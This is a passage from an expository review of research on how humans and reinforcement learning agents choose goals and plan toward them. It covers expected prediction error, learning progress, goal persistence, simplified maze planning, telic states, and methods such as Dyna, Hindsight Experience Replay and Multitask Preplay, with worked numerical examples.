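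Gershman's model starts with the corridor agent's goal-conditioned learning and adds an upper level at which the agent chooses its goal. The agent scores each goal using its own estimates, so two agents in the same situation can score the same goal differently. Gershman calls this score a subjective function.

The score is the total of all the prediction errors the agent can expect while pursuing the goal, with later errors discounted. Let *r* be the reward at each step, *E* the agent's estimate of value at that step, and *d* the discount. The first three terms of the sum are:

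```
first error        =     r0 +  d·E1 −    E0
d  × second error  =   d·r1 + d²·E2 −  d·E1
d² × third error   =  d²·r2 + d³·E3 − d²·E2
```

Every estimate except *E*0 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these estimates cancel. What remains is the discounted sum of the rewards, minus *E*0. On average, the discounted sum of the rewards is the true value, so:

expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

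The cancellation requires the agent to keep its estimates fixed while it adds up the errors. The estimates also must not grow without limit.

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the goal is cell 5 and the agent estimates the values of cells 3, 4 and 5 as 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Walking from cell 3 to cell 5 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 on the first step, 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the second, and no error at the end. The discounted sum of these errors is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.61, which equals the true value of cell 3 minus the agent's estimate, 0.81 − 0.2.

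For the three goals in the table, the rule gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and 0 − 0 = 0. For the learnable goal, the "true value" of 0.7 must be the value of a better policy that the agent has not yet found. If it were the value of what the agent would do now, it would be 0.2, the same as the agent's estimate, and the score would be 0. Gershman's formula allows the value of a better policy to be used because it scores each policy separately and the agent looks for the one with the highest score.

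Expected prediction error is signed, so results that are worse than expected count against a goal. Some earlier methods rewarded an agent for the size of its errors, regardless of their sign. Gershman argues that such an agent may spend a lot of time on goals that turn out worse than expected.

### Finished goals and self-deception

Gershman claims that his rule makes an agent lose interest in a goal once it has achieved it. The arithmetic supports this as long as the estimate catches up with the true value. If each round of practice corrects half the remaining error, the learnable goal's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125. An agent that maximised value would instead keep returning to the mastered goal.

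However, an agent can also lose a skill without noticing. Its estimate then stays high, and the rule gives it no reason to practise the goal again until it happens to fail. Another difficulty is that once the agent has mastered everything it can, all the scores are zero and it has no preference between an excellent outcome and a poor one. Gershman therefore also proposes a mixed score:

mixed score = *a* × true value + (1 − *a*) × expected prediction error

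With *a* = 0.2, the mastered goal scores 0.18 and the learnable one 0.54. With *a* = 0.8, they score 0.72 and 0.66, so the agent goes back to practising the mastered goal. In this example, the agent's choice switches when *a* is about 0.71. The mixed rule therefore drops mastered goals only if *a*, the weight on value, is low enough.

Gershman also claims that the rule is hard to cheat. An agent that can choose its own rewards could count every state as a success. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 10. Once the agent expects 10, its expected prediction error is zero and it gains nothing more from the trick, but until then the trick scores highly. In Gershman's basic model, the agent can't reward itself in every state because each goal is a single state.

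An agent could also inflate a goal's score by keeping its estimates low. If it never updated the estimate of 0.2, the learnable goal would keep scoring 0.5. Gershman replies that slower learning also reduces the value the agent obtains. This is a good reply if the agent uses the same estimates to choose its actions, because without learning it would not get better at reaching the goal. The reply is weaker if the agent learns its actions separately, because its performance could improve while its estimates stayed low.

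### How an agent could estimate the true value

If an agent knew a goal's true value, it would use that value as its estimate, and the score would always be zero. An agent using the rule therefore needs some other source of information about what it could achieve.

The agent could attempt the goal and compare the result with its expectation. Suppose it has found a policy that succeeds 70% of the time but still expects a success rate of 20%. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and subtracting the expected 0.2, gives a score of 0.8 for a success and −0.2 for a failure. These scores average 0.5, but they vary so much that the agent needs about 20 attempts to bring the typical error in the average down to 0.1. That is a lot of attempts just to choose a goal, and they provide no information about policies the agent has not tried.

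Alternatively, the agent could use its newest estimate in place of the true value and subtract an older one. The score would then measure learning progress. This is much easier to calculate, but it reflects past improvement, whereas Gershman's rule is supposed to predict future gains.

Pessimistic estimates inflate the score. If the agent estimates the mastered goal at 0.5 when its true value is 0.9, the goal scores 0.4, almost as much as the learnable one. This mistake tends to correct itself, because the agent practises the goal and learns its true value. Optimistic estimates can last longer. A goal with a true value of 0.7 and an estimate of 1 scores −0.3, so the agent avoids it and never learns that the estimate was too high. In practice, the effect depends on what the agent uses in place of the true value. If that substitute and the estimate are too low by the same amount, the errors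 cancel.

Gershman uses these biases to explain some puzzling behaviour. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing, as the rule predicts for optimists. Pigeons in a 1974 experiment chose an option that gave food half the time over one that always gave food, but only if coloured lights signalled whether food was coming. Gershman suggests the pigeons underestimated the value of the option with the lights. The rule can explain both avoiding and seeking information, so these cases are good evidence for it only if researchers can measure the bias separately.

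Gershman says his framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". He leaves open which settings work well, whether the method can handle very large numbers of goals, and whether it predicts people's choices.

### People choosing between four guessing games

Ten and colleagues tested whether people's choices follow learning progress. They analysed data from 382 online participants, who guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters from four families liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined their favourite food. In the next, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the answer depended on both features together. In the last, the answers were random, so nobody could learn them.

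After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more guesses, choosing the family each time. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. Everyone received $1, however well they did.

| Share of free choices | Expected a test | No set aim |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
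| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn for a test spent the most time on the family they could not learn. Even so, 88 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of those without an aim. Among people who did not master all three, those expecting a test tended to choose families that were too hard, and the others tended to choose families that were too easy.

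To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score:

score = *w*₁ × recent success + *w*₂ × learning progress

Recent success was the number of correct answers in the last 15 guesses, and learning progress was the change between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The researchers left out 17 people who had mastered nothing. A model that used both measures explained the choices of 71% of those who expected a test and 74% of the rest better than models based on success alone, progress alone, or random choice. Its lead was sometimes small, but the result suggests that people are sensitive to both success and progress.

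Following learning progress seemed to keep people from wasting time on the random family. Ten and colleagues found that about 64% of people who mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of people who mainly looked for low success rates. However, the researchers formed these groups after seeing people's choices, so faster learners might simply have had more progress to follow. The measure of progress is also noisy, because a run of lucky guesses about random monsters looks like progress.

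Gershman cites this study as evidence that people avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard, as his rule predicts. But Ten and colleagues did not compare learning progress with expected prediction error, so the results do not favour one over the other.

### Progress before the first success

Someone trying to open a combination lock fails at every attempt until the last one. Their success rate stays at zero until then, so it shows no learning progress, but each wrong combination leaves fewer to try. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this latent learning progress in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024). People can detect it only if they know how many possibilities there are and remember which ones they have tried.

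In their experiment, 175 university students played alchemists. On each of 144 turns, they chose one of six potions to make and then picked the ingredients, which had to be in the right order. A flask filled up if the recipe was correct and stayed empty if it was not. Some potions needed two ingredients and had 12 possible recipes, while others needed four and had 24. Two recipes could be put together to make a third, so a student who noticed this could solve the third potion sooner. The researchers tracked what remained to be tried:

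share left to try = 1 − (different recipes tried ÷ possible recipes)

After a student has tried nine wrong recipes for a two-ingredient potion, the share left is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. It falls to 0 as soon as the student finds the right recipe.

Of the models compared, one based on success and the share left to try best explained the students' choices. It accounted for about 63% of participants, while a model based on success and ordinary learning progress accounted for 12%. On average, students chose potions they had not yet made but were close to solving. Explaining this takes both parts of the model, because the share left to try is close to 0 for both solved and almost solved potions, and only the success rate distinguishes them.

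A student who kept trying the same potion out of habit would also often choose potions that were nearly solved. Molinaro and colleagues checked for this by adding to their models a general tendency to repeat choices. This improved the fit but did not change which model fit best. Many students also searched systematically. According to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people in the original experiment tested recipes in the order of the ingredients on the screen about 13 times on average. A systematic search makes it easier to know how many possibilities are left.

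Eight students instead mostly repeated a few potions they could already make. They succeeded on 67% of turns when they could choose the potion, but on only 46% in a final test that included every potion. The formula works only when the number of possible answers is small and known, so it can't be applied to learning the violin, for example. The study shows that people can notice hidden progress, but it doesn't provide a general way to measure it.

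### Staying with a goal when a better one appears

All these rules allow an agent to change its goal whenever another one scores higher, but people often stick with the goal they have. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, measured this reluctance with a fishing game. Thirty participants filled nets with octopus, crab or fish, and earned a reward only when a net was full. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched lost everything in it. The amounts on offer changed gradually and sometimes jumped.

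Suppose a net that holds 100 units already contains 60 units of octopus. If the octopus offer falls to 5 units a turn, filling the net will take eight more turns. If crab is available at 25 units a turn, starting again with crab will take only four, so the best choice is to throw away the octopus. Participants switched less often than a near-optimal computer model would have, and the difference grew as their nets filled up.

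They also paid less attention to the alternatives. In a separate task between turns, participants remembered the location of the seafood they were collecting more accurately than the locations of the other two kinds. Those with a larger difference in accuracy tended to persist more. As a net filled up, participants became less responsive to good offers for other seafood, but they remained more sensitive to a fall in the offer for their own.

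One explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already invested in it. This could explain some of the behaviour in the fishing game, but people also persist when they have invested nothing. In their later review of stubborn goals, Holton and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and only then learned what each would require. They tended to keep their original choice even though they had not started on it.

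A simple count illustrates the review's point that persistence saves mental resources. Suppose an agent has ten possible goals and needs 20 steps to reach one of them. If it evaluates all ten at every step, it makes 200 evaluations. If it evaluates them once, chooses one, and then checks only that goal at each step, it makes 30. It can also ignore information that matters only for the other goals, just as someone who has decided to make lasagne can ignore the ingredients for curry.

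A simple check on the current goal also lets the agent give up. The agent can compare its progress with a stored standard, such as its usual rate, and reconsider the alternatives only when progress falls below that standard. This fits the finding that people in the fishing game remained more responsive to bad news about their own goal than to good news about other goals. Such a check would also explain why people are often flexible about how they reach a goal. If the local shop has no lasagne sheets, they may drive to another shop rather than choose a different dinner.

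The fishing game does not show that the extra persistence was worthwhile, because it lost people rewards and the researchers did not measure how much thinking it saved. In a second experiment with 26 brain-damaged patients, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area behind the forehead, were less stubborn and did better at the game. But a game with three clearly displayed options requires much less planning than ordinary life. According to Science News' *This new year, maybe resolve to quit*, people with this kind of damage can struggle to hold down a job, and Holton says they "cannot structure the future".

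If persistence saves computation, people should be more stubborn when they have many alternatives or when information is costly. Holton and colleagues leave this prediction to future research. Beliefs about the situation certainly matter, since telling players more about the odds changed their behaviour in a different experiment on persistence, described in Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?*

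### Machines that choose what to practise

Computer scientists call an agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and learns to achieve them. Such an agent repeats a loop:

1. It generates possible goals or takes them from a list.
2. It selects one, for example by learning progress.
3. It attempts the goal.
4. It scores the attempt.
5. It uses the result to improve its policy and its estimate of how well it can do.

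Early systems carried out parts of this loop. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described artificial agents with a form of curiosity, and in 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built one that looked for situations where its prediction errors were likely to shrink. Also in 2007, Schembri and colleagues built a system with several "experts" that learned different behaviours and a selector that put one expert in control. During a "childhood" phase, the selector received the chosen expert's prediction errors as its reward, so it learned to choose experts that were likely to improve. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, published in 2013, repeatedly looked for the simplest problem it could not yet solve. Later robots used learning progress to acquire skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours.

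These methods require a lot of testing when there are many goals. With 25,000 goals, testing the agent once on each takes 25,000 attempts, and the results soon go out of date. If the agent instead updates its estimate only for the goal it has just practised, it misses improvements that carry over to similar goals. Designers can group similar goals together, but only if they know in advance which ones are similar.

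Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a small language model to estimate its own chance of success from the wording of a goal and a description of the scene. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, success at one also changes its estimate for others. The system keeps old copies of this estimator and calculates progress as follows:

progress = size of (present estimate − older estimate)

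The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a goal also scores highly if the agent is getting worse at it. This makes the agent more likely to practise skills it is losing. If two goals have progress scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the agent chooses the first three times as often. It also chooses goals at random, 100% of the time at the start of training and 20% of the time later on.

The researchers tested the system in Little-Zoo, a text-based world in which the agent picks things up, grows plants and feeds animals. A goal is possible only if the scene contains the right objects. For example, to grow a lion, the agent needs water to grow plants, plants to feed a herbivore and a herbivore to feed the lion. In the main experiment, 80% of the 25,000 goals were impossible, so an agent that chose goals at random would spend four-fifths of its time on them. Only 0.1%, about 25 goals, involved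 growing carnivores.

After 500,000 attempts, the agent with MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. Agents that chose goals at random or tracked progress separately for each goal did not reach this level. An agent with groups of goals defined by experts learned faster, partly because the researchers had put all the impossible goals in one group that it could easily avoid.

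MAGELLAN could also predict its success on goals it had never practised. Its estimates differed from its actual success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the method with expert groups. MAGELLAN's error was 0.30 for carnivores, the hardest category.

These predictions estimate the agent's present ability, and the system still uses past changes in them to guess where it will improve next. That guess can be wrong, because an estimate can change when the ability has not. If the agent has always achieved a goal 60% of the time but its estimated success rate rises from 30% to 60%, the formula counts the 30-point rise as progress. Gaven and colleagues also warn against generalising from a small model in a controlled world.

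MAGELLAN handles the selection step of the loop, but the researchers supplied the list of goals and the test of success, and decided that learning progress should guide the agent's choices. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) similarly argues that in curious and autotelic systems generally, an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, still determines what counts as development. As with hunger, a modeller could still describe MAGELLAN's choices with a fixed rule by enlarging the state. But a reward for success alone would lead it to keep repeating goals it had already mastered.

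## Planning through a maze with limited attention

An agent that has chosen a goal still has to plan how to reach it, and the goal determines which details matter. For example, a cyclist's map and a driver's map of the same town leave out different things. People may likewise leave details that don't matter for their goal out of their mental picture of a problem, because they cannot plan with every detail at once.

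### Which obstacles people notice

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same black walls in the middle, plus seven blue obstacles whose positions varied between mazes. Participants could see the whole maze as they moved. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked participants how aware they had been of each one.

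The researchers' model gives a score to every possible selection of obstacles:

score = value of the resulting plan − number of obstacles kept in mind

The agent plans in the simplified maze, but the plan's value depends on what happens in the real one. Each step has a penalty of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an agent that gets stuck forever receives a total penalty of 100.

Suppose a maze has three obstacles. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, and the shortest way around it takes 10 steps, or about 9.6 after discounting. Obstacles B and C are not in the way.

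| Obstacles kept in mind | What the dot does | Value of the plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs into A and gets stuck | −100 | −100 |
| A | Goes round A | −9.6 | −10.6 |
| A and B | Goes round A | −9.6 | −11.6 |
| A, B and C | Goes round A | −9.6 | −12.6 |

The best choice is to remember A and ignore the rest. But if B blocks a shorter way around A, someone who remembered only A would try that way, get stuck and score −101. The best choice is then to remember both A and B, even though the final route goes nowhere near B.

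People's reports of their awareness fitted the model. Of the 84 obstacles in the first experiment, those the model was likely to keep were much more likely than the others to score in the upper half of the awareness scale. But people also notice the obstacles they pass, and in this experiment an obstacle's distance from the participant's path predicted awareness even better than the model did.

Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles like B, which matter to the plan but are far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared as soon as the dot moved, so participants had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible locations for an obstacle and chose the one where it had been. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, and distance from the path now added almost nothing to the prediction.

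Two control groups answered the same memory questions without having planned. One looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while watching for a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a route a planner had taken. After the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the model still helped predict what the planners remembered.

A harder objection is that people may not simplify the maze before they plan, but instead try out routes in their heads and remember the obstacles they run into. Ho and colleagues simulated two such search methods and compared their own model with ten rival predictors in all, including distances to landmarks. Leaving out their model always worsened the predictions the most or second most. This is evidence against these two search methods, though people may search in some other way.

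The model also does not explain how people find a good selection of obstacles. Seven obstacles allow 128 selections, and the researchers' program made a plan for each one. A person who did this would work much harder than someone who planned once with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues use the calculation to identify the best selection, and leave open how people might approximate it.

Ordinary visual attention may help people simplify a maze for planning. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that people plan with the parts of a maze that are close together in space. They also form useful simplifications more easily when the relevant parts follow the natural left–right division of attention. The influence of attention varied considerably between people, which helped explain why they represented the same maze differently.

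### Breaking a journey into parts

People can also make planning easier by choosing an intermediate place to reach first. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone going from work to the post office, a route they rarely take. Going by way of a familiar café may take longer but is easier to plan.

Splitting a journey at a halfway point can greatly reduce the number of sequences a planner has to check. Suppose the journey takes eight moves, with three options at each. Trying every sequence means checking 6,561 of them. Planning four moves to the halfway point and then four more means checking only 81 + 81 = 162.

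Correa and colleagues' model scores a set of subgoals by the length of the resulting routes plus the time it takes to plan them, averaged over all the journeys an agent might make. The best subgoals therefore depend on how the agent plans. An agent that wanders at random until it finds the goal gains nothing from a subgoal, because it might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

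To test the model, the researchers had 806 people learn their way around networks of eight locations. They used 30 networks, drawn at random from the 11,117 possible ones, and arranged the locations randomly around a circle so that distances on the screen did not indicate which locations were connected. Participants made a series of journeys and then said which locations they would use as subgoals.

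Among the theories that explain subgoals by their purpose, Correa and colleagues' model made the best predictions when they combined it with a planner that searches one step ahead, then two, and so on until it finds the goal. The simpler rule of choosing locations that lie on many of the shortest routes predicted even better. In simulations, the rule and the model tended to select the same locations, so people may use the rule as a shortcut. But applying it exactly requires knowing the shortest routes between all 28 pairs of locations, so it saves effort only for someone who already knows the network well.

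Participants' stated subgoals were also only weakly related to their earlier routes. When several routes were equally short, 75.3% of the routes participants took passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5% expected by chance.

### When a nearby goal is hard to reach

Mental effort can also change how far apart goals effectively are. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, simulated agents that moved around a grid and measured distance as follows:

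distance = expected number of steps + (information used ÷ *b*)

An agent uses information, measured in bits, only when it acts differently in different cells. A small *b* puts a large penalty on using information.

In a grid of 5 by 5 cells, the centre is four steps from each corner. Taking the shortest routes, the agent used 1.42 bits to get from the centre to a corner and 5.42 bits to get back. If each bit counted as two steps and the agent kept to the same routes, the corner would be 6.84 steps from the centre, but the centre would be 14.84 steps from the corner. The distances differ because an agent heading for a corner can keep moving towards the two walls until they stop it, whereas nothing stops it at the centre.

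As information is penalized more heavily, the corners move closer together, even though they are the cells farthest apart in steps. This result assumes that bumping into a wall wastes a step but does no other harm. Archer and colleagues note that a larger penalty for bumping into a wall would move the corners apart instead.

Subgoals help these agents too, even when they make the route longer. In one simulation, an agent that could process almost no information had to move from a corner to the next cell along the edge. It used nearly the same mixture of moves everywhere, and in the corner it chose the necessary move only about 1.6% of the time. The distance to the goal was 73.9. When the agent first aimed for the cell diagonally next to the corner, then switched to a different mixture to reach the goal, the total distance fell to 10.92.

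That figure leaves out the resources needed to store two policies and switch between them, which would reduce the saving. Archer and colleagues did not test people, so their results show how goals could be arranged for a limited agent, but not that people experience distances this way.

### States that depend on the goal

In all this work, the agent starts with a full description of the world and leaves parts of it out. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) go further in *States as goal-directed concepts*, suggesting that the agent has no full description to begin with and that its goal determines which situations count as different states.

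Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace this idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the 7th century. He argued that people group different objects as "cups" because the objects serve the same purpose, such as drinking, not because they share some deeper similarity.

The theory builds on four definitions:

- An *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions, such as one walk to the park.
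- An *experience distribution* gives the probability of each possible experience. It depends on the agent's policy and its environment.
- A *goal* is a ranking of experience distributions, in which some may tie.
- A *telic state* is a set of distributions that tie. The name comes from *telos*, the Greek word for an end or purpose.

Suppose there are six routes from home to a park. Someone who only wants to reach the park has no reason to distinguish between them, so all six belong to one telic state. If the same person also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that do not. The new goal changes both how the person describes the routes and which ones are better.

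In the five-cell corridor, the programmer lists the cells first and then attaches a reward to one of them. The telic account instead derives both the states and their values from one ranking of experiences. Experiences that are equally good form a single state, and the order of the states takes the place of a reward. This is what Amir and colleagues mean when they say that description and evaluation emerge together.

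The agent learns by changing its policy to bring it closer to a telic state it prefers. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) calls the remaining gap the telic distance. It measures how unlikely the present policy is to produce experiences that look as if they came from the preferred state. For example, suppose someone wants to pass the café on 80% of walks but does so on only 50%. With natural logarithms:

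telic distance = 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.19

If the person starts passing the café on 70% of walks, the distance falls to 0.03.

Real agents cannot detect tiny differences, so Amir and colleagues allow some tolerance when deciding whether two distributions are equal. This creates a problem for their definition because the distributions no longer fall into separate groups. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, 80% counts as equal to 84%, and 84% to 88%, but 80% does not count as equal to 88%.

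### Inferring what rats want

Amir, Niv and Langdon illustrated the theory with data from rats. On each trial, a rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into a well on the left or right for a sugary drink. One odour meant that the drink was on the left, another that it was on the right, and a third that the rat could use either well. One well gave a larger or earlier drink, and these advantages changed between blocks of trials.

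The researchers assumed that each rat's goal had this form:

goal score = *w*₁ × (large drinks − small drinks) + *w*₂ × (short delays − long delays) + *w*₃ × (right pokes − left pokes)

Histories of the same length with the same score belong to the same telic state. For each rat, the researchers looked for the weights that gave the highest score per trial, among weights whose squares add up to 1. For example, suppose in 40 trials a rat gets 6 more large drinks than small ones and 8 more short delays than long ones, and pokes left and right equally often. The best weights are then 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and the score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10, or 0.25 per trial.

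Real rats had significantly larger weights for drink size and delay, but not for side, than simulated rats that chose wells at random. The analysis therefore identified the outcomes one would expect a rat to seek if it is thirsty or likes sweet drinks.

However, this is weak evidence for telic states. The best weights are the average differences in the counts, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. They summarise what the rats obtained and do not predict anything new. The researchers also did not measure how the rats represented the task, so the results do not show that the rats treated histories with equal scores as the same state.

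### What a reward model with attention can explain

Ho and colleagues' model, which accounts for the maze results, is a standard reward model with limited attention. The goal is given, and the agent receives a fixed penalty for each step and an extra penalty for each obstacle it keeps in mind. Correa and colleagues likewise add a penalty for planning time to an ordinary measure of route length. These experiments show that limited computation changes how people represent a task, but not that their goals differ from rewards.

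A model that gives more reward for larger drinks and discounts delayed rewards also fits the rats' behaviour. Amir and colleagues describe standard reinforcement learning as a special case of their theory, in which the goal is to collect as many rewarding observations as possible. The goal they fitted to the rats is a weighted count of observations and actions, so a reward function could express it equally well.

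The theories differ more in their starting points. Ho and colleagues begin with a goal, a set of states and a list of obstacles, and the agent chooses which obstacles to consider. Amir and colleagues derive the states and the evaluation together from the goal, but they still begin with the goal and a fixed list of possible observations and actions. They acknowledge that this replaces the need to explain the states with a need to explain what the agent can sense and do.

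They also propose that a limited agent should prefer goals whose telic states it can reach through small changes of policy. At the start of a game, a chess player who can plan only a few moves ahead gets little guidance from the goal of checkmate, but can act on the goal of controlling the centre. When a telic state is out of reach, their algorithm adds an intermediate one, much as Correa and colleagues' planner adds a subgoal. But the algorithm needs an existing goal to modify, so it does not explain where the agent's first goal came from.

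Amir and colleagues predict that telic agents will have an advantage when a task depends on a long sequence of events. For example, a rat might get food only after visiting several places in order, each within a time limit. They argue that an ordinary reward learner would generally need a separate marker for whether it had visited each place, so ten places would produce 1,024 combinations. But because the order is fixed, a counter from 0 to 10 and a timer are enough. The predicted advantage also depends on the telic agent already having a detailed representation of its goal, while the reward learner has to discover the task from rare food rewards. A fair comparison would give both agents the same information at the start.

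## Learning about goals that were only imagined

Agents mostly plan for the goal they have, but they can also use a world model to prepare for goals they have not pursued. Someone looking for coffee in a new neighbourhood may walk past a grocery store, then find it quickly a week later when the fridge is empty. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would not know how to get there, because it never went in and so received no reward there. Computer scientists have found ways for agents to learn how to reach a goal before they pursue it, starting with agents that practise their current task in simulation.

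### Simulated practice for the current task

The agent in the five-cell corridor needed five trips to learn the value of the first cell. A design called Dyna, which dates from 1990, gets more out of each trip. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes it as a loop:

1. The agent decides whether the next step will be real or simulated.
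2. It starts a real step from where it is, and a simulated step from any state it picks.
3. It chooses an action. The world, or the agent's world model, then supplies the next state and the reward.
4. After a real step, the agent updates its world model.
5. After either kind of step, it uses the prediction error to correct its value estimates and its policy.

After one trip, the corridor agent has the correct value only for cell 5, but it also knows where each step to the right leads. If it simulates the four steps that lead to cell 5 in reverse order, starting with the step from cell 4, and corrects the whole error each time, it gets all the remaining values: 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. If it picks the steps at random, it needs 16 simulated steps on average, but still only one real trip.

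Sutton tested Dyna in a 6-by-9 grid maze. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, the agent had usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Without simulation, it had learned only the last step of the route by the middle of its second trip.

Simulation also repeats any mistakes in the model. In another test, Sutton let the agents learn a long route and then opened a shortcut. More simulation doesn't help an agent whose model still has a wall where the shortcut is, because every simulated trip confirms the long route. Only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, that version collected slightly less reward than the others because it kept checking worse actions.

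In Dyna, the agent uses every simulated step to learn the task it already has. If it later needs to reach a different place in the maze, it can still use its model but not its stored values.

### Learning from a missed shot

A hockey player shoots and misses to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this idea into a learning method. The agent stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal it reached by accident.

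In the paper's simplest test, the agent flips one switch at a time in a row of switches, trying to match a target pattern. It receives −1 for every step that does not produce the target. Suppose four switches all start off (0000) and the target is all on (1111). The agent flips the first two and runs out of time at 1100.

| Goal stored with the attempt | Reward for first flip | Reward for second flip |
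|---|---|---|
| 1111, the original target | −1 | −1 |
| 1100, where the agent ended up | −1 | 0 |

Both flips look equally useless under the original target, but replacing it with the new one lets the agent learn that the second flip completed the pattern. This substitution is valid because the target affects which switches the agent chooses, but not what happens when it flips them. It requires a learning method that can use actions chosen for a different purpose.

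A standard algorithm solved this task with up to 13 switches, and the same algorithm with relabelling solved it with up to 50. Fifty switches have more than a quadrillion possible settings, so the agent could have reached only a tiny fraction of them. It succeeded because its neural network generalised from the settings it had reached to others. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, rewarding it only for success. The learned policies also worked on a physical robot.

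The designers still had to supply a reward function that could score any goal, and a rule for finding a goal that a given state satisfies. That rule was easy to write for the robot because the goal was a position, so the rule only had to return the object's position. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) extends relabelling to goals with a logical structure, which lets the agent draw goals from a failed attempt that are more informative than a complete description of the state it ended in.

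Relabelling needs no world model, but with it the agent learns only about outcomes it has reached. For example, someone who walks past the turning for the grocery store can learn from that walk how to reach the turning, but not how to reach the store.

### A trip to the grocery store that never happened

In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called Multitask Preplay. The agent starts from a path it actually took, simulates leaving it for another goal nearby, and stores what it learns. The researchers credit Leslie Kaelbling with first describing, in the 1990s, how to combine Dyna with simulation for many goals, but say that nobody had shown how well it worked.

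The method has six steps:

1. The agent pursues a goal and remembers the path it took.
2. Later, it replays part of that path.
3. At each point on the path, it picks another goal that it could have pursued from there.
4. Its world model simulates a short attempt at that goal, up to 15 steps in the maze experiments.
5. The agent uses the simulated attempt to update its value estimates for both the new goal and the original one.
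6. It also uses the real path to update its estimates for other goals it knows about.

Suppose a woman walks eight steps from home to a coffee shop. After six steps she crosses a square and notices a grocery store three steps away in another direction. That evening she replays the walk, and at the square she simulates turning towards the store. The simulated walk reaches the store, so with a discount of 0.9 per step, the square gets a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 for buying groceries. The value then spreads back along the real path to her home.

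| | Steps to coffee | Value for coffee | Steps to groceries | Value for groceries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 8 | 0.430 | 9 | 0.387 |
| Square | 2 | 0.81 | 3 | 0.729 |

When she next needs groceries, she can follow the stored values without planning. With only Dyna or only relabelling, the last column would still be empty after this walk.

The real path can mislead the agent in step 6. After the square, the woman went to the coffee shop and found no groceries there, but that does not make the square a bad place to start looking for them. The algorithm therefore uses the results of the real path only until the two goals call for different actions, then relies on its stored estimate. It also lowers its estimates for actions that never appear in its stored experience, because it could otherwise keep overrating an action that it never tries.

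Storing routes this way can make an agent miss better ones. Suppose a side street leads from the woman's home to the store in seven steps, which makes that route worth 0.478. She will keep going through the square unless one of her simulations happens to find the side street. If people use something like Multitask Preplay, they should show the same bias towards old paths.

### Old paths and fast first moves

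Carvalho and colleagues tested this in a series of maze experiments with 100 people each. Participants moved a red triangle through a maze to collect objects. They practised until they had reached each of certain objects eight times, and then had one attempt at reaching a new one. They could see the whole maze throughout.

In the first experiment, the new object was close to a practised one, and participants could reach it by a new path or by a longer path that followed a practised route most of the way. They reused the old path 62.4% of the time. They made their first move faster when they reused it, although it was longer. In the second experiment, the researchers opened a shortcut just before the test. The old path took 61 steps and the shortcut 55, but participants still reused the old path 62.8% of the time.

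Reusing the old path may have been sensible. If a routine step takes a quarter of a second, the shortcut saves about 1.5 seconds. Participants' longest pause in an attempt averaged more than 2 seconds longer than their next longest, so working out a new route could easily have taken more time than it saved.

The exact percentage depends on how much two paths must overlap to count as reuse, and the researchers did not preregister that rule. The choice of rule hardly matters in the first maze, which had essentially only two routes to the object. It matters more in the second, where the shortcut made many routes possible.

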